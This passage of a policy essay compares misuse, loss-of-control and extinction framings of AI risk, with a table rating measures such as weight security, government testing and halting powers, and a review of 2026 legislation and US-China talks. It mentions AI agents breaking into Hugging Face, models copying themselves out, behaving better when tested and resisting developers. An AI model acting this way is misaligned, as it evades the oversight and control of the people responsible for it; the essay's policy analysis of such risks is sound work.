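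This criticism is strongest when officials know what a model is for. For example, engineers can measure how often a system that helps soldiers choose targets makes mistakes. The criticism is harder to apply to misuse or loss of control, where the harm comes from something nobody intended the model to do. Khlaaf and Myers West regard much of the concern about autonomous models as speculative. But they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were unsafe by that definition.

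Starr's limit also shows why extinction fits awkwardly into the older method. Model B, the invented example used earlier, gave each person a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of being killed by it, which is a tenth of Starr's upper limit. Model B would therefore pass a test of individual risk alone, but it would probably fail a test of what engineers call societal risk, the chance that many people die at once.

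Khlaaf and Myers West follow Starr in saying that democracies use both measures, while autocracies rely too heavily on societal risk. They are right that elected legislators should choose the limit, and those legislators could set one for extinction.

Another objection, made by Lindsay (2025) in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is that some companies benefit financially from talk of superintelligence. Such talk attracts investment to AI companies, and safety rules can protect those companies from smaller competitors. Defense contractors benefit when officials fear that China will build superintelligence first. Lindsay put the chance that AI would surpass people at everything by 2041 at about zero, and worried more about officers trusting ordinary AI too much. The incentives he describes are a good reason to check what companies say, but they do not show that the danger is unreal.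 The objection also applies poorly to Coxon, who gave up his shares to issue his warning.

Hobson and Corry are more concerned with power. They fear that a small elite would pass off its own interests as humanity's, partly because whoever declares that humanity is in danger also tends to choose the remedy. They note that liberal states have already justified wars as protecting human life. A risk, unlike an attack, has no clear end, so measures against it can spread and become permanent.

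The Sanders-Casar bill is a useful test of this objection. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's pause would cover any system above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's general threshold. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the new federal department could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems. Congress would have to vote for these extensive powers and could repeal them. Lutnick's June order, made on behalf of one nation, needed no new vote. Emergency powers can concentrate authority under either framing.

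Talks between the United States and China are a better example of what Hobson and Corry fear. If the two governments agreed on limits for the most advanced AI, they would be deciding for everyone else. But two governments can agree much faster than 190 can, so people who want quick action on extinction risk may have to accept some of this inequality.

### What each measure would do

The effect of a framing depends heavily on the measures that follow from it, so the ratings below compare those measures directly. They are judgements based on how each measure works.

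| Measure | Reduces misuse? | Reduces loss of control? | Effect on agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Yes; thieves cannot remove the safeguards from a model they do not have | Partly; a model finds it harder to copy itself out, but can still misbehave inside the company | Mixed; fewer countries have to agree, but rivals may feel shut out |
| Government testing | Yes, if someone acts on the results | Yes, if the tests cover it and the model does not behave better when tested | Helps if states share their methods |
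| Power to halt a model | Yes | Yes, if it covers internal use and officials act before the model escapes | Helps; a government can promise to stop only what it is able to stop |
| Nationality limits | A little; they do not affect attackers at home | No | Hinders, even among allies |
| Misuse filters | Yes, until someone gets around them | Very little; they block users' requests, not the model's own actions | Little effect; foreigners benefit too |
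| DNA screening | Yes, for biology | Very little; it would also obstruct a model that tried to order DNA | Helps; suppliers trade across borders and can adopt common standards |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Very little | Yes, if people use the time to study the model | Helps if rivals also wait and can check on each other; one country waiting alone may fear losing its lead |
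| Incident channels between states | A little; governments can warn each other of attacks | A little; they limit the consequences of an escape | Helps |

Testing and the power to halt a model are the best candidates for leading from a narrow framing to a wider one. A government can create both to deal with hackers and later use them against a model that resists its developer, without building anything new. Filters and DNA screening are worth having, but they could leave a legislator satisfied while doing almost nothing about loss of control.

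A waiting period is hard to justify under the narrow framing because it does so little to prevent weapons or hacking. A government concerned only with misuse could therefore adopt every measure against it in the table and still let AI development outpace human oversight.

Securing model weights might slow development indirectly. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies. He suggests Congress could make companies prevent this theft before they train more powerful models. Such a rule would appeal to members who care only about China, and the delay would also give researchers time to study existing models.

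Wiblin also argues that tighter controls on chip exports would give the United States more bargaining power if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. They might, if Chinese officials are willing to bargain under pressure, because the United States could offer to lift the controls in exchange for something.

### The predictions and the record

The British and American institutes both had loss of control or "system autonomy" in their remit before they were renamed in 2025, so their history is not a clear test of whether agencies move from weapons to loss of control. Only the British institute kept that part of its remit afterwards. Evidently, an institute with skilled staff and early access to models can still lose part of its mandate when the officials in charge want a narrower one.

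Officials have not yet used a power meant for narrower risks to address loss of control. Lutnick showed in June that the Commerce Department could stop a model within hours, but Trump's main response to the summer's break-ins was a voluntary accord. There is better evidence that narrow framings lead to wider ones in Congress, where Mythos's hacking ability led Trahan to support a bill that also covers models evading control.

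States have begun to cooperate, but not in the order the hypothesis predicts. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 followed weeks of warnings about uncontrolled AI and did not develop from earlier joint work on biology or hacking. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

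According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Shared testing would be progress, because each government needs a way to check what the other says about its models.

Afterwards Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Trump also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. So the two countries are talking about human control but have not accepted any limit on what they build.

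Congress remained interested in AI risk after the June order, which is evidence against the substitute hypothesis that narrow action would satisfy members. Dozens of members called for urgent action in September. In November, the month of the new DNA screening policy, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The public does not seem satisfied either. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development.

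A narrow federal law could still replace wider state laws by overriding them. Stan reported that the Senate draft discussed in September would have overridden state AI laws. Trahan's reworked version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which would remove most of this danger.

The prediction that mandates will become fixed on misuse fits the Trump administration but not Britain, California or New York. Trump's focus on cyber capability looks like a narrow framing replacing a wider one, but he would probably have rejected wider rules even without a narrow program to point to.

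Of the three predictions that narrow framings replace wider ones, the one about rivalry has the most support. Lutnick restricted foreigners but did not restrict the training of stronger models. In November, the House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. But Trahan's Republican co-author, Obernolte, had not yet accepted her changes to the FRONTIER Act, which would place new duties on American developers.

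Those changes are also the best evidence for widening from within. According to a *Politico* report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Trahan wants to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This would extend the bill beyond weapons, hacking and escaped models to a danger that many people who fear extinction worry about most. Legislators have also kept loss of control among the listed risks in every major American state law on AI catastrophe since 2025, so this hypothesis has the best record of the three, at least outside the Trump administration.

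The evidence is still limited. Trahan's new text is only a draft, and she reworked it after Coxon's warning and a Democratic election victory as well as the break-ins. The extinction framing may therefore have widened the bill directly, without having to be on the narrow list.

Loss of control also narrows when legislators put it on such a list. California's harm threshold, for example, fits a single deadly or costly incident. Officials could deal with every escaped agent that meets the threshold and still miss a gradual transfer of power to machines. The narrow version of loss of control would then have replaced the wider one. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because its reporting rule sets no minimum level of harm.
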